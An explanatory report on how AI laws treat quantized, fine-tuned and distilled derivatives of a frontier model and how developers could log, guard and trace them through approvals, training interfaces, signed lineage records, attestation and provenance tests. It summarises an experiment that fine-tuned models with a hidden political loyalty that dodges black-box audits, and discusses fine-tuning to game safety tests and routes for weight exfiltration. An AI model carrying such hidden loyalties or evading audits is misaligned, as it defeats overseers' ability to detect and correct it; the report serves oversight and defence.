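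The cost condition alone would probably have excluded D3. Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices, which is $1.4 million for D3. Chips would have to rent for more than $7.20 an hour for D3 to pass the $5 million threshold. If the definition had also included the cost of generating the training text, which was the largest expense, the total would have been $6 million and D3 might have been covered.

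A student model like DeepSeek's would have been far below the threshold. Fine-tuning a 40-billion-weight model on 800,000 of M's answers would cost about $1,300 at the assumed price, and having M write the answers would add roughly $4,400.

A cost threshold also takes more compute to reach as compute gets cheaper. If M were trained at less than $1.20 a chip-hour, training would cost less than $100 million, so neither M nor any model distilled from it would be a frontier model under the 2025 text. The bill limited this problem by using prices at the start of training, so a model wouldn't lose its status when prices fell later.

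In 2026, lawmakers removed the distillation clause by repealing the whole article and replacing it with one modelled on SB 53. The new article also omits the definition of distillation. The removal is easy to overlook. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three other changes: a revenue test for large developers, lower penalties and a later start to enforcement.

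The new text also narrowed the law's coverage of internal use. In the 2025 version, "deploying" a frontier model included using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a developer needed a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before its own staff used a model in this way. Unauthorised use of a model counted as a safety incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, deployment means giving a model to a third party, and unauthorised access to the weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury or qualifies as another kind of incident.

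Although the amendment removed New York's only rule for models like D3, it clarified how the law treats fine-tuned models like D2. The 2025 text didn't explain whether a fine-tuned model's "final training run" was the original run or the fine-tuning. On the first reading, D2 cost $167 million to train and was covered. On the second, it cost $14,000 and was not. The amended law settles this by adding the two together. The amendment also introduced the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

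### The EU's single lifecycle

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act and intends to enforce it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The Commission observes that techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the compute threshold for creating a new model applies only to companies other than the original provider.

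Under this interpretation, D1, D2 and the checkpoints saved during M's training all count as M. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A developer can't avoid these duties by renaming a derivative. If a logging rule used the same definition, the logging duty would still apply to quantized and fine-tuned versions without any further test.

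D3 is harder to assign to a lifecycle. The guidelines mention distillation by name, which suggests that a provider's distilled models can belong to the teacher's lifecycle. But D3 learned its general abilities in its own run on 4 trillion tokens. That looks very much like a large pre-training run, so a developer could reasonably argue that it started a new lifecycle. A student made by briefly fine-tuning an existing small model is also hard to assign, since it would seem to belong to the small model's lifecycle rather than M's.

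If D3 is a separate model, its compute matters again. The Commission generally considers a model that produces language to be general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train, and D3 took ten times that. Above 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. Recital 111 of the Act counts the generation of synthetic data towards the total, which makes sense because it takes much of the compute in distillation. This brings D3's total to 4.3×10²⁴, less than half the threshold. D3 would easily exceed the threshold if M's own training counted too, but so would any model, however weak, that was trained on a large enough set of M's answers.

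Unlike the state laws, the AI Act doesn't rely on compute alone, and its 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption. A model also poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. A very capable student model could therefore be covered at any level of compute, but the Commission would have to learn of it first.

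The Act applies less clearly to models that never leave the company. According to the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Kwon and Casper describe a recital that also covers a provider's own model once it becomes part of a system the provider puts into service. If M is already on sale in the EU, D1 and D2 are covered without either rule, because they are the same model as M. The Act might not cover a model kept entirely for research and development, and regulators would receive detailed reports on a model only once it was on the market.

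### Outside companies and the one-third rule

If another company modifies the model, however, the Commission considers that company the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

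A third of M's training compute is 4×10²⁵ operations. If an outside company had made D2, it would have used 1/4,000 of that amount. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute may use a third of 10²⁵ instead, about 3.3×10²⁴, but D2 is also far below that threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

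The rule sensibly aims to spare small companies from heavy duties whenever they adapt a model for a customer. But it is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The review by Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model for less than 1% of the original training cost. Removing a model's refusals can cost even less. A logging rule that used the one-third test would exempt almost every derivative that staff make.

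### D1, D2 and D3 under each definition

The table applies each definition to the three derivatives, using the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. In every row except the last, the developer of M made the derivatives itself.

| Definition | D1 (4-bit copy) | D2 (fine-tuned) | D3 (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Derivative: a copy changed without fine-tuning | Probably not, if read literally: $14,000 is below $10 million | No: not a copy, and 10²⁴ is below 10²⁶ |
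| New York, 2025 text (replaced) | Probably: M's training took 1.2×10²⁶ and $167 million | Unclear: $167 million or $14,000, depending on which run is "final" | No: $1.4 million is below $5 million |
| California, Illinois and amended New York | Yes: 1.2×10²⁶ | Yes: 1.2×10²⁶ + 10²² | No: at most 4.3×10²⁴ |
| EU, M's own developer | Same model as M | Same model as M | Disputable; as a separate model, 4.3×10²⁴ is below 10²⁵ |
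| EU, an outside company | Not a new model: almost no compute | Not a new model: 10²² is below 4×10²⁵ | A general-purpose model in its own right: 10²⁴ is above 10²³ |

Under the last row, an outside company that made D3 would take on a provider's duties if it put the model on the EU market, but one that made D2 would not, even though D2 is probably much more capable.

D3 is lightly regulated nearly everywhere because the laws trace a model's origins through its weights. Under the state laws, a fine-tuned model's compute total includes its parent's compute because it started from the parent's weights. A distilled student gains its teacher's ability through text, so the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total. Creating the skills that M passed on to D3 took 1.2×10²⁶ operations, but D3's total includes none of them.

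Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would close this gap, but a spam filter trained on a few thousand of M's answers would then count as a model with more than 10²⁶ operations behind it. New York's drafters tried to exclude such cases by requiring capabilities similar to the teacher's and a minimum cost. The first condition rightly concerns what the model can do, though the bill doesn't say how to determine that. The second could also exclude capable models, because distillation is attractive largely for its low cost.

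A logging rule could use the EU's lifecycle as its basic definition, so that every version the developer makes from one pre-training run counts as the same model. It could add New York's deleted clause to cover distilled models, without the $5 million minimum or the requirements that the student be smaller and learn by supervised training. The rule would then cover D1, D2 and the earlier checkpoints from the day they were created, and D3 if its capabilities were similar enough to M's.

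## How could custody and logging be extended to derivatives?

A developer could adopt an inheritance rule that any model made from controlled weights, or trained on a controlled model's outputs, carries its parent's logging duty until someone independent of its users releases it from that duty. Published proposals supply parts of this rule. Forethought suggests logging fine-tuning and allowing access to guardrail-free models only through interfaces that record their use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, applies its security requirements to every copy of the weights inside a company, including copies that researchers make for their own work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a frontier model's outputs as critical assets because someone could use them to distil it. The rest of the rule, including automatic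 inheritance and independent release, is an inference from these proposals and from the nuclear safeguards described earlier.

Custody matters for logging as well as for preventing theft, because anyone who holds a copy of M's weights can run or retrain it with software that keeps no log. RAND wrote mainly about preventing theft, as did Thiergart and colleagues. RAND sorts security measures into five levels. The third should probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and the fifth might stop the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted an early standard for the fifth level and want developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

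This section describes the measures in the order in which staff make a derivative. Suppose an engineer wants to fine-tune M on 4 billion tokens of code to make D2, which would be better at finding software flaws.

### Approval before training

The engineer first files a request that names M as the parent and describes the data, the compute, the purpose and the intended users. Someone outside the engineer's team then approves or rejects it.

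At its third level, RAND wants several people to approve each intentional copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Requiring the same approval for full fine-tuning would be a small step, because fully fine-tuning M also produces a second 800 GB model. Thiergart and colleagues require two people for operations on protected weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

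Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key, K, between two people. The system generates a random string of bits, A, for one of them, and gives the other

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of K wherever A has a 1. Either string looks random by itself, but applying the same operation to both gives K. Two people can still collude, and rotating the approvers makes that harder.

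One objection is that requiring a committee for each experiment would halt research. Forethought suggests asking for more signatures and deeper review as a project uses more compute, since large projects are more likely to produce a powerful guardrail-free model or a loyalty that others can't detect. This would reduce the paperwork, but compute can't be the only test, because making D2 costs about $14,000 at the prices assumed earlier, and removing M's refusals could cost much less. A developer might instead give teams standing permission for routine kinds of fine-tuning, up to a compute limit, and require a second signature for any job that starts from a guardrail-free model or is likely to produce one.

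Forethought also recommends dividing development between teams. If one team writes the code that generates training data and another runs the training, a member of either team will find it harder to insert a hidden loyalty than someone who controls both stages would.

### Training without handing over the weights

According to Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, perhaps 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers do it with scripts on machines that can read the weights. That figure is an informed guess, but if it's roughly right, most of these researchers could save a copy of the weights, train it further and run the new model without leaving any record of its outputs.

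The alternative is to let researchers train a model without giving them a copy of it. In 2024 RAND sketched an interface for this with two functions. One takes inputs and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other takes gradients, which are measures of how small changes would affect the model's error, and passes them back through the model.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is a commercial service that works in a similar way. The customer writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer, while Thinking Machines keeps the model on its own chips. Each round of training has two main steps:

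1. The customer sends some examples and a loss function, which scores the model's errors. The server runs the model on the examples and computes the gradient, g.
2. The customer tells the server to update the weights. In the simplest version of this step, the server replaces each trainable weight θ with θ − ηg, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The customer can also ask the model for sample answers, to check how training is going, and tell the server to save a checkpoint. This is enough for most common kinds of fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning. If D2's engineer worked this way, the 4 billion tokens would go to the server and the scores and samples would come back, but the 800 GB of weights would stay where they were. The server would also receive every request, so it could log them all.

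Tinker lets customers download the weights they have trained, which an internal version would have to prevent. Tinker also trains only low-rank adapters, which are small add-on files, whereas D2 is a full fine-tune. Redwood Research thinks such an interface could easily support full fine-tuning, but the server would be less efficient because it could no longer handle many users' adapters together on one copy of the parent. Thinking Machines argues that adapters do as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes. If that holds for D2, it could instead be an adapter of about 3 GB that never leaves M's server.

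RAND warns that an interface can expose a model's weights without copying them, because a user may be able to recover them from many small answers. It specifically mentions functions that accept any loss function and return the result. Tinker's flexibility about loss functions is a large part of its appeal to researchers. Its loss functions score only the model's outputs, which is narrower than what RAND describes, but a security team would still need to check exactly what an internal version of Tinker returned.

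#### Limits on how much data can leave

For researchers who need to run arbitrary code on the weights, RAND suggests a server that limits outgoing data, for example to 400 KB an hour. RAND advises setting the limit on the assumption that a thief would take only 4 bits per weight, because 4-bit copies work well, and then adding a safety margin.

At 400 KB an hour, about 3.5 GB could leave in a year. The limit therefore protects large models much better than small ones:

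| Model, stored at 4 bits per weight | Size | Time to leave at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 200 GB | 57 years |
| D3 | 20 GB | nearly 6 years |
| DeepSeek's smallest R1 student | 0.75 GB | 11 weeks |

So a developer would have to set a separate output limit for each derivative instead of copying M's. RAND accepts that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. The experts it consulted already disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them very useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely hamper legitimate work.

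#### Who would still need the weights

Redwood Research expects that most research at frontier companies could be done without direct access to the weights of powerful models. Engineers who make models run faster can usually work with early checkpoints, and research on initial training mostly uses small models. The main exception is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Redwood is less sure about quantization, which may need the final model. The engineers who make D1 may therefore need direct access to M even if those who make D2 don't.

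RAND's option for such work is a computer or room cut off from every network, with no storage devices going in or out and at most 50 people allowed to use it. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter. They would confine protected weights to isolated "Weight Enclaves" that run only tested and cryptographically signed code, and they would ban interactive coding there. This would be very slow for researchers used to changing a line and rerunning the program, but they could experiment faster outside the enclaves, without direct access to the protected weights.

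I would expect researchers to resist the enclaves far more than the training interface.

Redwood Research reports that researchers are already happy to run models on a central server instead of setting up their own. It argues that the change would be worthwhile even if 10% of researchers still needed direct access, because security staff could then concentrate on that 10%. Redwood had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports and planned to keep using it, so it may favor the design somewhat more than the average researcher does.

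### A record of each training job

A training interface produces much of the necessary record as a by-product. *Checkpoint Management*, a guide to the Tinkex software library for using Tinker, shows that each checkpoint's address includes an identifier for its training run, and that users can look up its base model and adapter settings.

For D2, the log would also need the names of the requester and the approver, the loss function, the compute used and the training data. RAND recommends logging sensitive interactions with weights in a system where software can add entries but not edit them and, at its fourth security level, using hardware to protect the logs.

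Storage isn't much of an obstacle. At roughly four bytes of text per token, D2's training data take up 16 GB, a fiftieth of the space D2 itself needs. Reinforcement learning can generate far more text, since the model makes many attempts at each task. A developer could keep everything from unusual jobs and a random sample from routine ones, though a sample may miss the run that matters. Reading the records is harder, and companies would have to automate most of it, as Anthropic did when it searched stored transcripts.

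Legal exposure is a more serious objection. A list of everything that went into a model would interest anyone suing over the use of their writing or personal data. A developer could reduce the exposure by giving an outside custodian only hashes of the data. The hashes would reveal practically nothing about a large dataset's contents, but an auditor could use them later to confirm that the files the developer handed over were the originals. The developer would still hold the files, and a court could still ask for them. Fixed retention periods would help if the developer set them before a dispute arose and kept records long enough to catch misuse that develops slowly.

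### Tests after fine-tuning

Forethought suggests automatically testing models after fine-tuning to see whether they still follow the developer's rules. Tests of D2 might show that it had become better at finding software flaws, as intended, but had also stopped refusing to help with attacks. Reviewers would then know to treat it as a guardrail-free model, even though the engineer hadn't asked for one.

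But Forethought warns that fine-tuning might be used to game such tests, and a later experiment supports the warning. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views to act on them when this would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger.

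Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of drawing out the behaviour through conversation, such as questioning the model directly or writing the start of its answer. All five failed every time when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. An automated auditing agent couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals either. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questioning worked in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three models.

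Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model rated random samples of the training conversations for signs of concern. It identified some of the harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less precise as their share fell. This is good evidence for keeping D2's training data as well as its test scores. The researchers used low-rank adapters, which Tinker supports, so a training interface alone wouldn't have prevented this kind of tampering.

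Data inspection has limits too. The harmful conversations in this experiment openly encouraged violence or sabotage, so they are relatively easy to recognise. But in the subliminal learning experiments described earlier, a preference passed from one model to another through filtered lists of numbers. Redwood Research says it is unclear whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect malicious fine-tuning that someone is trying to hide. Logging of D2 should therefore not stop just because a test result is clean.

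### Registration and signed lineage records

Once training and testing are over, the system registers D2. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) already asks the companies that sign it to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. It also asks for alerts when someone copies weights to a device that the company doesn't manage. This registry records where the weights are. A lineage record would add where they came from:

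| Entry | Contents for D2 |
|---|---|
| Parent | Hash of M |
| Data | Hash of the 4 billion tokens of code |
| Method | Hashes of the training program and its settings |
| Compute | 10²² operations |
| Result | Hash of D2 |
| People | Requester and approver |
| Tests | Scores, and changes in what the model refuses |

The registry then signs the record. A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private one that only the signer holds and a public one that anybody can use to check the signature:

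signature = Sign(private key, H(record))

If someone later changes the parent listed in the record from M to a harmless small model, the record's hash changes and the signature no longer matches. If another engineer makes a 4-bit copy of D2, the copy's record lists D2 as its parent, and an auditor can follow the chain back to M. A merged model's record would list both parents, and a distilled model's record would list its teacher.

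A signature shows who vouched for a record, but the record may still be false. An engineer could enter the wrong parent model at the start and still get a valid signature. An auditor also cannot check the entry by repeating the training, because the same code and data can produce different weights each time.

### Hardware-attested training

Hardware attestation would make it harder to enter false information. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype built by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and the security company Mithril Security. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers.

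When the server starts, it measures its own software by hashing the firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and important system files. The TPM combines each new measurement, m, with the value already in one of its registers, R:

R ← H(R ‖ m)

This works like the hash chain described earlier for usage logs, so changing any of the measured software changes the final value. AICert also produces a certificate that links the hash of the trained weights to the program and dataset used to produce them, and to the software running on the machine.

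If D2's engineer trained it on such a machine, an auditor could confirm that the training used exactly the 4 billion tokens in the archive. The certificate would also need to include M's hash, since the parent is the most important entry for an inheritance rule.

The certificate shows which data the engineer used, but someone still has to establish that the data and the parent model were safe. Lamerton and Roger's altered models, for example, could have come with flawless certificates. Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they write that a verifier could also confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They acknowledge elsewhere that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned data or models.

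The prototype is also far from meeting a frontier developer's needs. It covers only fine-tuning, runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and requires publicly available data. When Aguirre and Millet described it, no outside party had audited it and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to prove their identity and configuration without relying on the computer that hosts them. They report that current chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's main processor. Commercial designs also aren't built to resist physical attacks, which matters if the suspect is an insider who can enter the data centre. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI developers would need to press chipmakers for them well in advance.

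Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that use it. A derivative of M trained elsewhere would have no certificate or registry entry, so an investigator would need another way to recognise it.

### Running and deleting D2

D2 can now move from the training server to the servers that staff use without the engineer handling it. Those servers could check each model's hash against the registry and load only registered models. RAND says that sufficiently capable models should have no separate interface that bypasses monitoring. For models without guardrails, Forethought suggests requiring permission from several people as an alternative to logged interfaces. A cautious developer could require both.

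Each log entry should include D2's hash and a link to its lineage record. A reviewer who searches for uses of M can then also find uses of D2 and its copies, whatever they are called.

Outside evaluators complicate the promise to log everything. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* says companies mustn't undermine external tests by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. The rule makes sense because a developer that could read the tests could train its next model to pass them. The company could record who ran D2 and when, while the evaluators kept the inputs and outputs.

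Forethought notes that reading logs after the fact helps significantly only when misuse requires many harmful responses. A gradual plan to gain power probably would require many, but a single successful cyberattack might be over before anyone read the logs.

Some derivatives need to exist only briefly. Forethought suggests making guardrail-free models case by case for particular evaluations, and perhaps deleting each one afterwards. If D2's engineer had removed the model's refusals for a two-week security test, deleting D2 afterwards would leave one fewer dangerous model for someone to misuse. The registry would help, because staff can delete only the copies they know about.

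Investigators couldn't examine a deleted model if its logs later looked suspicious, so the developer could instead keep an encrypted copy under a split key. Keeping one closely guarded version without guardrails may also be safer than having every team make its own. Evaluators still need such a version, and the EU code asks companies to give them the version with the fewest safeguards.

### Custody of outputs used for distillation

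D3 requires control over text as well as weights. M generated 4 trillion tokens to train it, about 16 terabytes of text, or 20 times the size of M's own file. Thiergart and colleagues propose protecting weights partly by limiting how much data can leave an enclave, but they note that this assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Because D3's training text is much larger than M, staff would have to train D3 inside the enclave or carry the text out on encrypted disks, with someone recording each transfer.

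A smaller distillation job is harder to contain. The 800,000 samples in the earlier DeepSeek-style example take up only about 16 GB. At a limit of 400 KB an hour, copying them out would take more than four years, but M could generate only about 28 tokens a second for all its users combined. That might be tolerable on a research server, but it would make M useless as an everyday assistant.

If a company treated every model answer as a controlled asset, it would end up tracking most of its own documents, because staff paste answers into code, emails and reports. A more practical rule would cover only collections of outputs that staff assemble for training. Each training request would have to list any model that wrote the data, set the tasks or graded the student model's attempts.

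The training interface could compare the submitted data with M's usage log to catch undeclared copying, though it would miss paraphrased text. RAND also recommends watching for queries that look like distillation and adding up their volume across a user's sessions and across all users. Large volumes are often legitimate inside a developer, so the system could match each bulk request to an approved job and flag the rest for follow-up. It should check bulk exports from the usage log the same way.

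None of this works for text that has left the company, since M's customers keep its answers and may publish them. The inheritance rule should cover only deliberate training on M's outputs. Otherwise, as described earlier, nearly every later model would count as a descendant of M.

### If executives suspend the rules

All these measures depend on people who work for the company's leaders. RAND's approval process includes a senior executive, which helps protect against a rogue engineer but does little against executives acting together. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets the company decide which models need protection and has its own security chief or site security manager certify its facilities. A chief executive who wanted an unlogged copy of D2 could press employees to reclassify it.

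Forethought says security must hold up against even the most senior insiders. It argues that a single leader cannot remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service.

A developer could apply the same idea to its registry by giving an outside body one part of the signing key. If the servers load only models with a valid signature, nobody inside could add a model or change a model's recorded parent without the outside body's help. The outside body could also receive the latest hash of the usage log each day, so that it would notice if the log stopped or someone rewrote earlier entries. Suspending logging would require a log entry stating who ordered it and why.

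Under this arrangement, research would stop if the outside body were slow or its systems failed. The company would therefore want an emergency override, which an executive could also abuse. To limit this, the override could work for only a few hours and alert the outside body immediately. Someone who controls the data centre could also replace the server software with a version that doesn't check signatures. Attestation would reveal the replacement if the outside body checks the certificates, but the body would also need the authority to act on what it finds.

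Forethought recommends that a dedicated team try to get unauthorised access to guardrail-free models under realistic conditions. For derivatives, the team could have a senior executive urgently ask an engineer for a private copy of D2, giving a plausible reason, to test whether the engineer refuses and whether the outside body hears about it.

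## Can a derivative be recognised if nobody declares it?

Suppose an auditor finds a model with no lineage record on a company server, and its maker says it is unrelated to M. If the maker built it from M's weights, statistical tests can usually reveal the connection. The tests are much less reliable if the maker only trained it on M's outputs.

To recognise an undeclared derivative of M, the auditor needs a measure that changes only a little when the model changes a little. A hash doesn't work, because even a slightly altered copy of M has a completely different hash.

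### What a provenance test does

A provenance test measures how similar a suspect model is to a possible parent and compares this with the similarity expected between unrelated models. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the suspect was not derived from the parent. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if that assumption is true. A very small p-value is evidence of a connection.

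A similarity score means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores for pairs of unrelated models, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

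Control models, which the auditor knows to be unrelated to the suspect, provide this comparison. They should resemble the possible parent in purpose and training, since any two models trained on similar text will agree fairly often. Good controls may be scarce inside an AI developer, whose models probably share data, design and vocabulary. If the controls all come from other companies, that overlap could make every model from the developer look like a relative of M.

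Tests also differ in the access they need. Some compare the weights directly, some need the probabilities that the suspected model gives to possible next tokens, and some need only its text. An outsider often gets only text, but an internal auditor could insist on all three kinds of access.

### Comparing answers to random prompts

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models short random prompts with no obvious continuation and compared the first token of each answer. They measured similarity as the share of prompts on which two models gave the same token. They then checked whether the suspected derivative agreed with its possible parent significantly more often than with every control model.

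For example, suppose a suspect agrees with M on 43% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The difference, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.43 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.415 × 0.585 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4

where 0.415 is the average of the two shares and 0.585 is 1 − 0.415. This gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis. If the shares stayed the same over 3,000 prompts, z would be about 2.4 and the p-value about 0.01, and the auditor would flag the model. With several controls, the test applies stricter limits to keep the overall risk of a chance result below 5%.

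Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the real parent–derivative pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were real.

Testing with more prompts identified more derivatives but made each flag less reliable. A large sample makes even a slight similarity statistically significant, and that similarity may come from shared training data. The choice of controls also mattered. With only four controls picked at random, 55% of flags were correct in one set of models and fewer than 10% in another, more varied set.

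Nikolić and colleagues suggest using the test to trace models across product teams in a large organisation, which is close to what an auditor of M would need. However, the largest models they tested had a hundredth as many weights as M.

### Prompts made for one parent

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built prompts for each parent instead of choosing them at random. Their software picks two words and adjusts the end of a prompt until the parent is only slightly more likely to start its answer with one than with the other. A derivative usually inherits this slight bias, while an unrelated model would share it only by chance. About 300 such prompts make up the parent's fingerprint.

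The suspect's score is the percentage of these preferences it shares with the parent. The auditor flags any suspect whose score is well above the average for unrelated models. For instance, if unrelated models averaged 52% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 64%.

The researchers tested five parent models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, against 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized models. The table shows the range of detection rates across the five parents and the highest false-alarm rate (the share of unrelated models flagged by mistake).

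| Derivatives | Access to the suspect | Detected | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Probabilities | 90.3–96.7% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Text only | 86.7–96.1% | 1.5% |
| Quantized | Probabilities | 87.5–95.7% | 0.5% |
| Quantized | Text only | 81.2–98.4% | 1.2% |

Making a fingerprint for an 8-billion-weight model took about 60 hours on one chip. Checking a suspect model then took 14 seconds using its output probabilities, or 28 minutes using its text alone. The fingerprint has to stay secret, because someone who knew it and controlled the suspect model could defeat the test.

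Most of the derivatives that Hu and colleagues missed were much worse than their parent models. The fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B that went undetected, for example, had lost roughly 20% on a general benchmark. This is somewhat reassuring for a logging rule, though a model can do badly on general tests and still be good at the one task that matters.

Both methods did far worse in a later comparison. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested them on 770 pairs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, and 98 of those pairs were related. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the random-prompt method detected 19.4% of the related pairs and the fingerprint method detected 7.1%.

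Much of the problem seems to have been formatting. Chat software wraps a user's prompt in extra text, such as standing instructions, so a parent and its derivative may not receive the same input. When the researchers gave every model the bare prompt, the best of the older methods detected 81.6%. An internal auditor can do this too, but only with direct access to the model, not through a finished product.

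Zhang and colleagues also developed their own test, called Stemma, which detected 87.8% of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. Shared mistakes can reveal a derivative, just as they can reveal copied homework. When the researchers varied the suspect models' instructions and settings, Stemma detected 93.5%.

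### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to get exact p-values without control models. A palimpsest is a reused parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing. Language models similarly retain traces of old training data, but they retain recent data better. Developers normally shuffle the data, so how well an unrelated model retains M's training texts shouldn't correlate with the order in which M was trained on them.

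To test a suspect, the auditor takes a sample of M's training texts and notes each one's position in the training run. The auditor then obtains the probability that the suspect gives to each text, and calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between probability and position. If the suspect is independent of M's training run, ρ should be close to zero. With n texts, the strength of the evidence is roughly

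z ≈ ρ√n

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, even for an unmodified model, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives a z-score of 1 over 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, and 10 over a million texts, which practically rules out chance. The auditor needs about a tenth as many texts if they use an unrelated model to adjust for how predictable each text is.

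The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) in all but six cases. The trace also survived in one OLMo model after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, with a p-value still below 10⁻⁴.

The test also exposed an apparent error in a public model's documentation. According to its name and description, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on data with duplicate texts removed, but its pattern of memorization followed the order of the original dataset (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a lineage record lists the right parent.

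This method suits a developer whose models are all trained on similar data, because two models trained on the same texts in different orders don't look related. But it can't distinguish a derivative of M from a separate model trained on the same texts in the same order. It also requires the developer to have kept a record of that order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone, without querying it. One method matched phrases in the text against the training data and needed at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred tokens, but it involved repeating the last part of the parent's training on reshuffled data, and they mostly tested it on models with 3 million weights. Repeating the last 2% of M's training would cost about $3.3 million per copy at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

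### Comparing the weights

If the auditor can read the suspect's file, recognising a quantized or fine-tuned copy is much easier. One common measure is the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical sets score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. The five weights in the earlier quantization example score 0.999 against their 4-bit versions, although rounding changed three of the five.

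The modelDNA software compares samples taken from the same positions in two models, along with several other statistics. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion weights and takes about two minutes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the software on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent model. It identified every parent and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With only 107 comparisons, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

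The software can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. The maker of one model had published the proportions of its three parents as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the software estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar. It also needs a list of candidate parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to handle several possible parents. The method repeatedly tests for an unusually similar model and sets it aside until none remain, while limiting the rate of false attributions.

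Weight comparison would probably identify D1 and D2 within minutes. It works less well when a derivative has a different shape from its parent. The modelDNA software found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate disguise can also defeat the comparison. A low-rank adapter stored in its own file wouldn't match M either, though nobody can use it without M.

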